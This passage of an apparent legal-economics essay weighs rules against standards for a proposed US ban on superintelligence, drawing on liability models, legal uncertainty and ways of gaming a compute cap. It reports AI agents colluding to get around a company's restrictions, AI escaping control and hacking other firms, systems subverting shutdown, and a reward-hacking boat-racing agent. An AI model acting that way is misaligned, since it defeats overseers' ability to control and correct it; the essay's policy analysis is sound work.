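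To use this analysis, a legislature would need figures for all these costs and for the share of people who would seek advice under each form. Eric Posner (not Richard Posner, who wrote with Ehrlich) doubts in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that it could get them. If hearings revealed every relevant quantity, the legislature would also know what the best rule would say, so it might as well enact that rule and save the courts from repeating the work. If the hearings revealed only whether a rule or a standard is cheaper, the legislature would first have to decide whether they were worth their cost. That decision would also require information, and the legislature would have to decide whether gathering it was worthwhile, and so on without end.

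Posner thinks this difficulty is hard to ignore when the subject is how lawmakers save themselves effort, though he does not consider it fatal to economic analysis in general and accepts that models can draw attention to the right variables. He also argues that real legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. The AI testing bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938, seems to be an example. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as the revoked executive order of 2023, and copying a number takes much less work than deriving one.

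The objection counts against anyone who claims to have calculated that a ban should be a rule. It is weaker when the quantities being compared differ enormously. A legislator can tell, without knowing the price of legal advice, that a clause affecting thousands of software companies will cost more to interpret than one affecting five.

### What companies know about their own costs

Kaplow's comparison is mainly about discovering how harmful an activity is. A regulator may also need to know how much a precaution would cost, and companies usually know this better than officials. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) finds that this difference in knowledge can be a reason to prefer a standard.

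In their model, a regulator must set one requirement for a whole industry. A precaution's public benefit is greater than its cost to some firms and smaller than its cost to others. The model is general, but suppose for illustration that the benefit is 10 and the precaution costs a low-cost firm 4 and a high-cost firm 16. Society gains 6 when a low-cost firm takes the precaution and loses 6 when a high-cost firm does, so the regulator should require it if more than half the firms have low costs.

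A regulator that writes a rule has to guess firms' costs of complying. Under a standard such as "take due care", firms act first, each trying to anticipate what the regulator will eventually demand, and the regulator can infer something about their costs from what they do. But some firms guess wrong. Those that do too much waste money, and those that do too little must make expensive changes later.

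With AI, the precaution might be to remove a model's ability to help hackers. A developer can measure how much ordinary programming skill the model loses as a result, but officials may not know. If a law forbade only "undue" help with hacking, officials could see how many developers removed the ability and how much skill their models seemed to lose, and then decide what to require of everyone.

This works best when there are many small firms, since none of them can do much to influence the eventual requirement, whereas a single large firm can manipulate it. Suppose that adding the precaution late costs an extra 8. A low-cost firm that skipped it would now have to spend 12 to produce a benefit of 10, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The firm can foresee this and deliberately skip the precaution. A rule prevents this, provided that firms expect the regulator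 to enforce it even against a firm for which compliance has become too expensive.

Frontier AI looks more like the single large firm than the crowd of small ones, because there are few leading developers and changing a finished model may mean repeating much of its training. The small number of developers, which made a standard inexpensive in the earlier example, is here a reason to distrust one. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest that their analysis could extend to outright prohibitions, where firms that avoid an activity because they expect a ban make the ban more likely. An AI company that voluntarily gave up a research method would show officials that it could manage without it, and its competitors might keep using such methods partly to avoid giving the same impression.

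All of this depends on the benefit of the precaution being between the low cost and the high cost. If the benefit exceeds even the high cost, every firm should take the precaution, and the regulator gains nothing by learning their costs. Supporters of a ban think this is true of superintelligence itself, because in their view no commercial loss could outweigh the danger. Private costs matter more for the precursors, since a system that speeds up AI research might also speed up medical research, and its developer probably knows by how much.

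### Harm that comes before the judgment

The invented totals for rules and standards left out the harm the law is meant to prevent. Suppose a violation causes harm of 10,000, and a standard's vagueness makes each of five developers one percentage point more likely to commit one. The expected extra harm is 500, while the standard saved only 13.1 in legal costs. A badly chosen number in a rule could cause just as much extra harm, which would favor the standard. When the possible harm is very large, the better form is the one that prevents more violations, because drafting and advice cost little by comparison.

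A standard is particularly weak here because its content may be settled too late. Kaplow says the main advantage of waiting for a court to settle an open question is that more information may become available. But he notes that one case supplies only one data point, and that commissioning a study is often a better way to learn. With superintelligence, that data point could be the catastrophe. Cases would also be scarce. If there are five developers and each has a two per cent chance of coming before a decision-maker, the expected number of cases is 0.1, so most likely there would be none.

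How serious this is depends on the time between the violation and the harm. S. 5493 would punish development, so a prosecutor could in principle charge a company after it trained a forbidden system but before the system hurt anyone. That is fairly realistic for many precursors. A model that is good at hacking, for example, may stay on a company's servers for months, and a court could order its destruction. Charging the company in time is less realistic for a system that could disempower humanity, if the danger begins soon after training, because complex trials take years.

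A rule that officials enforce only after the event has much the same weakness. If a company secretly exceeds a compute cap and the resulting system causes a catastrophe, the clarity of the statute will not have prevented it. Irreversible harm is therefore mainly a reason to enforce the law early. It favours rules indirectly, because an inspector can count chips or operations during a training run more easily than judge whether the unfinished model will exceed human abilities.

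Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed when early enforcement is worthwhile. He compared liability, under which people pay for harm after they cause it, with safety regulation, which controls their behaviour beforehand. Either method can use rules or standards, so the choice between liability and regulation is separate from the choice between rules and standards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each method costs to administer.

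The inability to pay is the most important of these for superintelligence. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) formalises the argument. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*, and it pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

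Suppose that a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is 1/(2 + *x*) and the harm is 10,000. The best level of care is then 98, which reduces the probability to 1 per cent. A company with assets of 100 that is certain to face a suit will spend only 8, which leaves the probability at 10 per cent. If the chance of a suit is one in four, it will spend 3, and the probability rises to 20 per cent. Even though the company judges the risk correctly, it takes too little care because most of the loss would fall on other people.

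Shavell remarks that even large firms can often do harm that is great relative to their assets. Human extinction would be the extreme case. No company could pay for it and nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit would provide no incentive to prevent it. Developers would still want to save their own lives, but their lives are a very small part of what everyone would lose. The penalties in S. 5493 do not remove the problem either. Dissolution takes at most everything a company has. Prison can deter a manager with no assets, but only if the government catches the violation while a court still exists to sentence the manager.

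Regulation avoids the problem because a party must take the required care before it may act. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot observe how much harm each party might do, so it sets one level of care suited to the average party. (He calls this level a "regulatory standard", but it is a rule as the term is used here because it is fixed in advance.) Parties that are safer than average must take too much care, and more dangerous ones may take too little. Regulation is better than liability if parties have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or pose similar enough risks.

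Often the best policy is to combine regulation with liability, setting the regulatory requirement somewhat lower and relying on liability to make the most dangerous parties do more than it requires. But when a party's assets or the chance of a suit are very low, liability adds nothing to regulation. A ban on superintelligence is such a case. For lesser AI harms, such as those from a faulty medical program, companies can usually pay, so liability may provide much of the incentive to take care.

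### Applying a standard before the act

Regulators and courts can apply a standard before people act, since licences and injunctions can rest on a general test such as "no unacceptable risk of exceeding human control". Kaplow also mentions anticipatory adjudication, in which someone asks for a legal decision before starting an activity. The objection that the harm would be irreversible therefore does not rule out a standard.

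Licensing is expensive because every project needs a decision, not just the few that lead to disputes. The table extends the invented example by requiring everyone to apply for a licence, and assumes that each decision costs the same as a court case.

| Form of law | Who reaches a decision-maker | Total cost | 5 actors | 5,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2% of actors | 20 + 0.12*n* | 20.6 | 620 |
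| Standard | 2% of actors | 2 + 1.1*n* | 7.5 | 5,502 |
| Rule | Everyone | 20 + 1.1*n* | 25.5 | 5,520 |
| Standard | Everyone | 2 + 6*n* | 32 | 30,002 |

Licensing raises the cost of both a rule and a standard, but it raises the standard's cost more because each decision under it takes more work. When only two per cent of actors reached a decision-maker, the standard was cheaper for up to 18 actors. When every actor needs a decision, the rule is cheaper from the fourth actor onwards, so the small number of AI developers is no longer a good reason to save on drafting. For five companies, though, the standard costs only 6.5 more, and a government might gladly pay that if the standard caught dangers that a numerical rule would miss.

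Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that officials ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not any harm has occurred, while a negligence case begins with an accident. If one project in a thousand causes harm, a court examines one project and a regulator may have to examine all thousand. Waiting for harm saves work when the harm is a broken window or a car crash, but that saving is worthless if the one harmful project causes the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

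Delay adds to the cost. A developer with staff and chips waiting for approval loses money every week, and so do the hospitals or factories that would have used a harmless system. An agency could decide faster by looking less closely, but the extra mistakes would do more harm than the time saved was worth. Kaplow notes that accuracy is worth more when a decision controls future conduct, because the decision directly determines what happens next. The price of 5 per decision is probably too low for a licence to train one of the world's most powerful models.

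An injunction needs fewer decisions than a licensing system, but officials have to hear about the project first. A developer that works in secret, or that believes its system is safe, will not ask a court for permission. A licensing system puts the burden on the developer, because training without a licence is itself an offence and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. That advantage disappears if the duty to apply depends on vague words too. If a statute required a licence for "potentially superintelligent" projects, thousands of developers would have to ask their lawyers whether they needed to apply.

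The agency would also know less than a court does after the event, because it would have only a plan to judge. S. 5493 partly addresses this by requiring a second approval before public deployment, when there is a model to test. But a second review roughly doubles the number of decisions, and it comes too late if the dangerous step was training the model or using it inside the company.

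## How much activity an uncertain boundary deters

Legal advice is useful only if a lawyer can predict what a court will decide. No court has interpreted a phrase such as "greatly accelerate" AI research, so a developer who pays for the best advice may still be told it has a one-in-three chance of losing in court, and must then decide whether to go ahead anyway.

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty can make people either too cautious or too bold. In the simplest case, a person can only go ahead or stop. Going ahead brings a benefit *B* and a probability *p* of a penalty *P*. Someone who cares only about the average result goes ahead if *B* exceeds *p* × *P*.

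### Two invented projects

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a harmless project is worth 50 to its developer. If *p*, the chance of being penalised, exceeds 5 per cent, the expected penalty is more than 50 and the developer drops the project. A developer that is 94 per cent sure the project is lawful would therefore still drop it.

Suppose a prohibited project is worth 900 and *p* is 0.6. The expected penalty is 600, so the developer goes ahead, even though conviction is more likely than acquittal. The law has then deterred the harmless project but not the prohibited one.

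A clear, enforced line in the right place corrects both mistakes. The harmless project's *p* falls to zero, so its developer keeps the full 50. The prohibited project's *p* rises to one, and the certain penalty of 1,000 outweighs the gain of 900, so its developer drops it. If the law is perfectly clear but inspectors discover only 60 per cent of violations, the prohibited project goes ahead as before. The harmless project is still safe, because an inspector who finds it has nothing to charge. Vague wording can both let prohibited projects through and deter harmless ones.

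A legislature that cannot make the line clearer might raise the penalty, which can stop the prohibited project but also deters more harmless ones. Any penalty above 1,500 stops the prohibited project, since 0.6 × 1,500 is 900. At 2,000, however, the developer of the harmless project gives up once *p* exceeds 2.5 per cent instead of 5. If the chance of punishment is 4 per cent, the expected cost rises from 40 under the old penalty to 80 under the new one, and the harmless project is no longer worth pursuing.

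### Choosing how far to go

Calfee and Craswell's full model covers decisions about degree, such as how much of its research a company lets AI do or how long it tests an AI model. An actor picks a level *x* of a risky activity, which brings it a benefit *B*(*x*) and causes other people harm *L*(*x*). The socially best level, *x*\*, is where one more unit would add as much harm as benefit.

The actor does not know where a court will draw the line. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the line turns out to be below *x*, which would make the actor liable. If anyone over the line must pay for all the harm, the actor expects to gain *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). Starting from *x*\*, going slightly further changes this expected gain at the rate

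[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

where *L*′ and *F*′ are the amounts by which the harm and the probability of liability rise with each extra unit. If the result is positive, the actor goes too far, and if it is negative, the actor stops short of the best level. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens deterrence. The second reflects the fact that a more cautious actor is less likely to be liable at all.

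Suppose a company hands over exactly the best amount of research to AI. The last unit it handed over added 1 to its benefit and 1 to the harm, the total harm is 50, and the chance of liability is one half. Giving up that unit costs the company 1 and saves it 0.5 on average, because it pays 1 less in the half of cases where it is liable. If giving up the unit also lowers the chance of liability by two percentage points, the company saves another 1, which is 2 per cent of 50. The total saving of 1.5 exceeds the cost, so the company becomes more cautious than it should be. If the chance of liability falls by only half a point, the total saving is 0.75, which is less than the cost, so the company will go beyond the best level.

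If companies expect the court to draw the line within a narrow range, those near that range tend to be too cautious, because pulling back slightly greatly reduces their risk of being found in violation. If the court could draw the line almost anywhere, pulling back slightly does little to reduce that risk, and companies tend to go too far.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on the kind of penalty. If violators pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a slight violation costs them almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to too little caution. A fixed penalty can deter much more. If it is 1,000, lowering the chance of liability by two percentage points saves an expected 20, far more than the 1 it costs to give up a unit. The best fixed penalty in this example would be only 50.

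Dissolution under S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill, is close to a fixed penalty, because a company can lose its charter only once, however slightly it crossed the line. The model therefore predicts that companies will stay well back from the boundary where a small design change would clearly reduce the risk of conviction. A company whose whole business depends on AI-assisted research may have no such change available. Its choice is closer to one between stopping and going ahead, and it might take the risk.

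A familiar formula in the economics of punishment sets the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, so a harm of 100 with a one-in-four chance of punishment calls for a penalty of 400. Calfee and Craswell show that this works only in special cases. If vague law already makes people too cautious, a larger penalty makes the problem worse, and the best penalty may be less than the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, found that the formula generally fails under two of the three ways of setting penalties he compared. A sponsor of S. 5493 therefore can't justify severe penalties merely by pointing out that convictions would be uncertain.

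Companies usually dislike this kind of uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* notes that sophisticated corporations will even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. A company that has already chosen its best level of caution gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly when the law becomes vaguer, but it is fully exposed to the greater risk that the regulator will object. An AI company might therefore prefer a rather low compute cap to a general standard that it would probably satisfy.

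### Harmless work lost under a rule and a standard

A precise rule also prevents harmless work if its threshold is low. Drafters who fear a catastrophe and do not know how much training compute is dangerous have good reason to set a low one. The cap then stops every harmless project above it, including very valuable ones, and no developer can hope for an exception from a court.

This invented example compares the losses under a standard and under a rule for 100 harmless projects. The projects are worth 20, 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 each to their developers, with twenty projects at each value and a total value of 29,400. Under the standard, 60 projects are so plainly lawful that their developers see no risk. Another 25 have a 4 per cent chance of punishment, and the other 15 have a 20 per cent chance. Under the rule, inspectors stop every project above a compute cap. A high cap stops 5 projects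 and a low cap stops 20. The five values are equally common in each of these groups.

| Form of law | Harmless projects lost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, penalty of 1,000 | 14 | 610 |
| Standard, penalty of 2,000 | 22 | 1,760 |
| Standard, penalty of 10,000 | 35 | 6,760 |
| Rule, high cap | 5 | 1,470 |
| Rule, low cap | 20 | 5,880 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the standard stops nearly three times as many projects as the high cap but destroys less than half as much value. This is because developers facing doubt give up their least valuable projects first, whereas the cap applies regardless of value. Doubling the penalty stops another 8 projects, worth 1,150. At 10,000, the standard does more damage than the low cap because every developer in the riskiest group gives up. The penalties in S. 5493 are probably near that end of the table, since a dissolved company would lose everything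 it has.

Doubt about what the law prohibits first deters the projects worth least to their developers. That is a poor reason to leave doubt in a ban on superintelligence, because the prohibited projects that continue will also be the most valuable ones, and a company that expected to control a superintelligence would value it enormously. A project's value to its developer can also differ greatly from its value to everyone else. A university test of whether a model resists being shut down might earn nothing, and doubt would stop it before it stopped a profitable advertising system.

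The table slightly overstates the losses under a rule, because some developers could shrink their projects to fit under the cap. They could also shrink their projects under a standard, but they wouldn't know how much was enough.

Whether either loss is acceptable depends on what the law prevents. Doubling the penalty is well worth the loss of 1,150 in harmless work if it stops one project that would do 10,000 in harm. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept any of the losses in the table, provided the law stops it, but those who doubt that the danger is near will give more weight to the lost medical and scientific work.

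### Doubt about meaning and doubt about enforcement

The basic calculation uses a single probability, so it makes no difference whether a developer might escape because inspectors are few or because a court might read the statute narrowly. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested whether people treat these two kinds of doubt alike. In experimental surveys, several hundred students in Israel and the United States each answered questions about one version of a hypothetical scenario. The versions had the same expected sanction and differed only in the source of the doubt. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but imperfectly enforced.

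This may be because people who break a clear law have to admit to themselves that they are breaking it, while an imprecise law lets them believe they are complying. If AI developers react the same way, a standard will deter less than *p* × *P* implies. It would stop fewer harmless projects but also fewer prohibited ones, and letting prohibited projects go ahead is the more serious mistake if the prohibited system could cause a catastrophe.

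Students answering questions about a scenario are quite different from managers who risk prison and have a legal department. Company lawyers are paid to estimate *p* and may insist that managers take it seriously. But managers and engineers have salaries, shares and years of work that depend on that estimate. The experiments are a reason to expect vague wording to deter somewhat less than the arithmetic implies, but they don't show how much less for AI companies.

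In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, Korobkin (2000) accepts that the choice between rules and standards affects incentives but drops the assumption that people always respond rationally. One reason is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret unclear matters in one's own favour. Suppose the true chance of punishment for the project worth 900 is 0.95. A rational developer would stop, since the expected penalty is 950. A developer that has convinced itself the chance is only 0.85 expects a penalty of 850 and goes ahead. A phrase like "greatly accelerate" leaves far more room for this bias than a count of training operations does.

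Korobkin also mentions hindsight bias, which makes events seem more predictable once people know they happened. After an AI system has helped hackers shut down a hospital, a jury may decide that the developer consciously ignored an obvious risk, even if the risk looked small beforehand. Developers who expect juries to reason like this will be more cautious, including about harmless projects. Hindsight bias therefore works against self-serving bias, but it does little to help a prosecutor who brings charges before any harm has occurred.

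The form of a law may also change what people want and what they consider right. Korobkin argues that it affects people's preferences by changing what they believe they are legally entitled to. A company with a clear right to train models with up to 10^26 operations might fight harder against a lower cap than one that was never sure of its rights. He also expects rules and standards to differ in how well they signal a community's norms. A ban on AI that could disempower humanity makes its moral purpose obvious, which might encourage an engineer to report a violation, while an engineer who reads only a number in a statute may see it as a technicality.

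Some standards are easy to follow. Korobkin contrasts a manufacturer who may dump a by-product "where reasonable", and so has to study its health risks and the neighbourhood, with one who only has to follow industry practice, and so can just look at what its competitors do. A law requiring AI developers to follow industry practice would be equally easy to obey, but it would be useless as a ban if the leading companies were all trying to build superintelligence.

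### Whether S. 5493 covers today's systems

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason that S. 5493 would outlaw AI systems that already exist. Schlangen relied mainly on the sponsors' own statements. Their press release said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursor characteristics. Schlangen conceded that people could debate whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but pointed out that the bill also covers AI that can "automate" it, with no such qualifier.

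This is awkward for the sponsors, but a press release is weak evidence of what AI systems can do. The most detailed outside evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic, a leading developer, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers could interview staff and see data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

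METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On the company's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

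On a simple reading of these figures, AI use raised the pace of improvement by about 70 per cent, because 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. At the ends of METR's wider range, the same 80 per cent share gives increases of 24 per cent and 160 per cent. A court could reasonably call the larger figure "great" and the smaller one modest, so even an eleven-week expert investigation would not settle whether the bill covers these models. The comparison is also with 2024 and 2025. If AI tools already helped researchers then, the increase over using no AI at all would be larger.

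METR also warned that the index could mislead, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and because growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model thought on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a whole company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

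The word "automate" is no easier to apply. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI served mainly as an assistant in research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The models of October 2026 therefore probably automated research if the word also covers single steps, but probably did not if it means replacing people throughout.

A similar phrase has already proved hard to apply within the industry. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company seemed to have crossed it. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard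 to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic can later revise what it concludes in that report, but a defendant under S. 5493 would have to wait for a verdict to learn whether it had broken the law.

Other developers can learn only a limited amount from METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A competitor therefore lacks much of the information it would need to work out whether its own models accelerate research as much as Anthropic's.

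S. 5493 could also make investigations like METR's, which Anthropic invited, rarer. Under a law that punishes recklessness, an outside report that a model greatly accelerates research would be strong evidence against any manager who kept using the model. Companies might then avoid commissioning such reports, unless the law protected those that did or required every company to submit to them. The public would lose findings like the one described in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, in which METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

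People also disagree about how existing systems compare with humans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning benchmark, though only in one of two test set-ups. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, disputed that it was. If Astra matched humans but did not exceed them, OpenAI would have a better defence under the sponsors' wording of 23 September than under that of 3 September, though the precursor list could still apply.

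### The sponsors' reply

Covering present systems may be deliberate, since the bill's sponsors want to stop some of what companies are doing now. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sanders summed up his position as "slow it down" in an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times.

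The sponsors also base their case on recent events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In the July incident at OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The statement adds that all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The sponsors also said from the start that the bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

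Whether the bill is over-inclusive depends on its purpose. If the purpose is only to prevent a future superintelligence, a ban on an existing model that helps engineers write code looks much too broad. If it is also to stop AI from speeding up AI research while nobody can reliably control the result, the same model may be exactly what the law should cover. Schlangen's article shows that the bill could reach much further than its title suggests, but the bill's sponsors can accept this and still defend it.

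Others share some of the sponsors' concerns but think the ban goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Someone who agrees with him could think it reasonable to stop today's most advanced systems for two years but over-inclusive to stop them for twenty, because safety methods might improve enough in that time to make the forbidden work harmless.

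The sponsors' reply also fits the bill's aim better than its wording. Casar, who co-wrote the bill, described its target in the Orlando Advocate as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", but the bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" also covers a system that only helps human researchers. Developers would have to guess whether courts would follow the bill's wording or Casar's narrower description. Whether a criminal law this unclear gives them fair notice is a separate question.

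If the sponsors do want to halt particular existing systems, general wording is a weak way to do it. Like the developer whose project was worth 900, a company that earns billions from such a system may keep going if it sees a 40 per cent chance that a court will read "greatly" narrowly, while a small software company with a harmless product gives up at a much lower risk that the ban covers it. Congress could avoid this by naming the systems it wants to stop or defining them by measurable features.

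Enforcement could make the boundary uncertain again. If prosecutors read the precursor list literally, they might have grounds to act against many products and would probably have to choose a few. Korobkin points out that a rule officials enforce rarely or at random effectively becomes a standard, because people can no longer predict the legal result of what they do. Developers would then have to predict which companies the government would prosecute, and that could depend on politics as much as on what their models can do.

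## Gaming at the boundary

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union soon planned a missile that would set off on an orbital path and come down on its target before completing a circuit. An object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth once, so the missile complied with the treaty, even though it could evade the American early-warning system and strike the United States. The Soviets agreed to a wider ban in 1979.

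*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the missile as one case of a general failure. A legal rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant a fast race. The agent scored more by circling to collect power-ups and never finished the course. A compute cap could fail in the same way, because a company can comply by staying under the cap, whatever the resulting system can do.

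Lawmakers can misspecify a rule in good faith. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Technical progress can also make a proxy unreliable without anyone intending it. Gaming is harder to contain because people search for gaps in the rule on purpose and then tell their clients about them.

### What planners do to a simple rule

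Tax lawyers have long experience of this kind of gaming. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains why small gaps in a tax rule grow. A simple rule taxes common transactions correctly and gets some unusual ones wrong, which costs the government little while they remain unusual. But taxpayers rearrange their affairs to use the transactions that the rule taxes too lightly, so those transactions become common. The legislature adds a provision to close the gap, tax planners find another, and the code gets longer. Weisbach proposes a general anti-abuse provision, which makes gaps less profitable to exploit and so lets the legislature keep the simple rule.

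The same reasoning applies to a compute cap. Suppose that without a cap, one in a hundred dangerous projects would use a training method the cap does not count. Drafters who studied current practice might decide to ignore the method. Once the cap is in force, however, that method is the only lawful way to build a dangerous system, and forty of the hundred might use it. Evidence collected before a law takes effect therefore tends to understate how much the law misses.

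An anti-abuse provision works only if judges apply it. *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021) describes how textualist judges, who give priority to a statute's words, have increasingly rejected or limited the doctrines that American courts use against abusive tax schemes. These judges worry that the doctrines make it harder for taxpayers to rely on the law.

Courts can follow a statute's wording even when they recognize that doing so undermines the statute. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player that copied files from a computer, a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any recorder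 could avoid the royalties if the music passed through a computer first. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests that legislators write the purpose into the statute and instruct courts to follow it, which even strict textualists would have to respect. It also notes that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work.

Some tax scholars would keep clear lines anyway. *When the IRS Prefers Not to* concedes that clear lines almost always lead to new forms of tax planning, but prefers them to a system in which honest planners face uncertainty and the government often fails to act against the worst abuses. That trade-off is reasonable in tax, where a loophole costs revenue until somebody closes it, but it is worse for a ban on superintelligence if the first company to use a loophole could cause the catastrophe.

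### Ways around a compute cap

The simplest response to a cap of 10^24 operations, the figure in Scher and colleagues' treaty, is to train with 9.9 × 10^23. This is not an abuse in itself, just as a driver who does 69 where the limit is 70 is obeying the law. It defeats the cap's purpose only if a model just under the cap is about as dangerous as the models the drafters meant to stop.

Chip exports show how quickly companies redesign products to fit a numerical limit. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department took a year, until October 2023, to extend the restrictions to those chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to control any further redesign "the very next day".

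If a legislature lowered the cap, developers would gather just below the new one. It could instead attach lighter duties to smaller runs, as the treaty does by requiring reports of runs above 10^22. Officials would then at least know about the projects closest to the cap. But every developer with a run in the hundredfold range below the cap would have to report, and most of them are probably doing nothing dangerous.

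A developer could also divide the work into several runs. If the law counted each run separately, three runs of 5 × 10^23 operations that built on one another would all be lawful, although together they exceed the cap by 50%. Three different companies could each do one of the runs. To prevent this, the law could add up all the computation that went into one system and treat companies that act together as a single developer.

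That change would affect people who never planned to evade anything. Suppose a company publishes a model that it trained with 9.99 × 10^23 operations, and a university improves it with another 2 × 10^21. The university's run is one five-hundredth of the permitted size, but the total is over the cap. The law would also have to say when companies "act together", which could mean common ownership, a shared investor or merely a research agreement. The numerical rule would then depend on how courts interpret that phrase.

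A law that counts only some of the stages that make a system capable leaves another gap. If it caps only initial training, developers can still use more computation for later training, for generating artificial data, or for running the finished model longer on each question. The treaty partly closes this gap with a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training. A drafter could go further and count every operation that contributes to a system's performance, including those in everyday use.

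Counting everyday use toward the limit would be drastic. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If ten million people each received 5,000 tokens a day from a homework assistant of that size, it would reach 10^24 operations in a hundred days and break the law without any further training. Counting the computation used to generate artificial data would be less drastic, but a small company that used a chatbot to write examples for its spam filter would then need to know how much computation the chatbot had used.

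Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a technique known as distillation. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities with much less computation. A drafter could respond by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. But DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the treaty's cap, so no one could then train a model of any size on its answers. Exempting existing models would leave the best of them available for distillation.

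Even without an exemption, a developer might not be able to comply. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and web text now includes a lot of unlabelled AI writing. The law could cover only developers who deliberately train on another model's answers, but prosecutors would then have to prove intent, which a cap otherwise makes unnecessary.

All these corrections increase the number of people who must ask whether the law applies to them, and keeping that number low was one of the cap's main advantages. The treaty's limit on chip clusters makes some evasion harder with less of this burden, because a developer who splits a project among several runs still needs the chips. But the limit does not prevent distillation, which may need little computing power.

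*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly and regulate the uses and impact of AI systems instead. This advice suits a law on hiring software, but a ban on development has to apply before a system has any use or impact to regulate, so its drafters need some proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which also favours fewer proxies, accepts that a measure such as training compute was almost certainly necessary for the reporting duties in the 2023 executive order.

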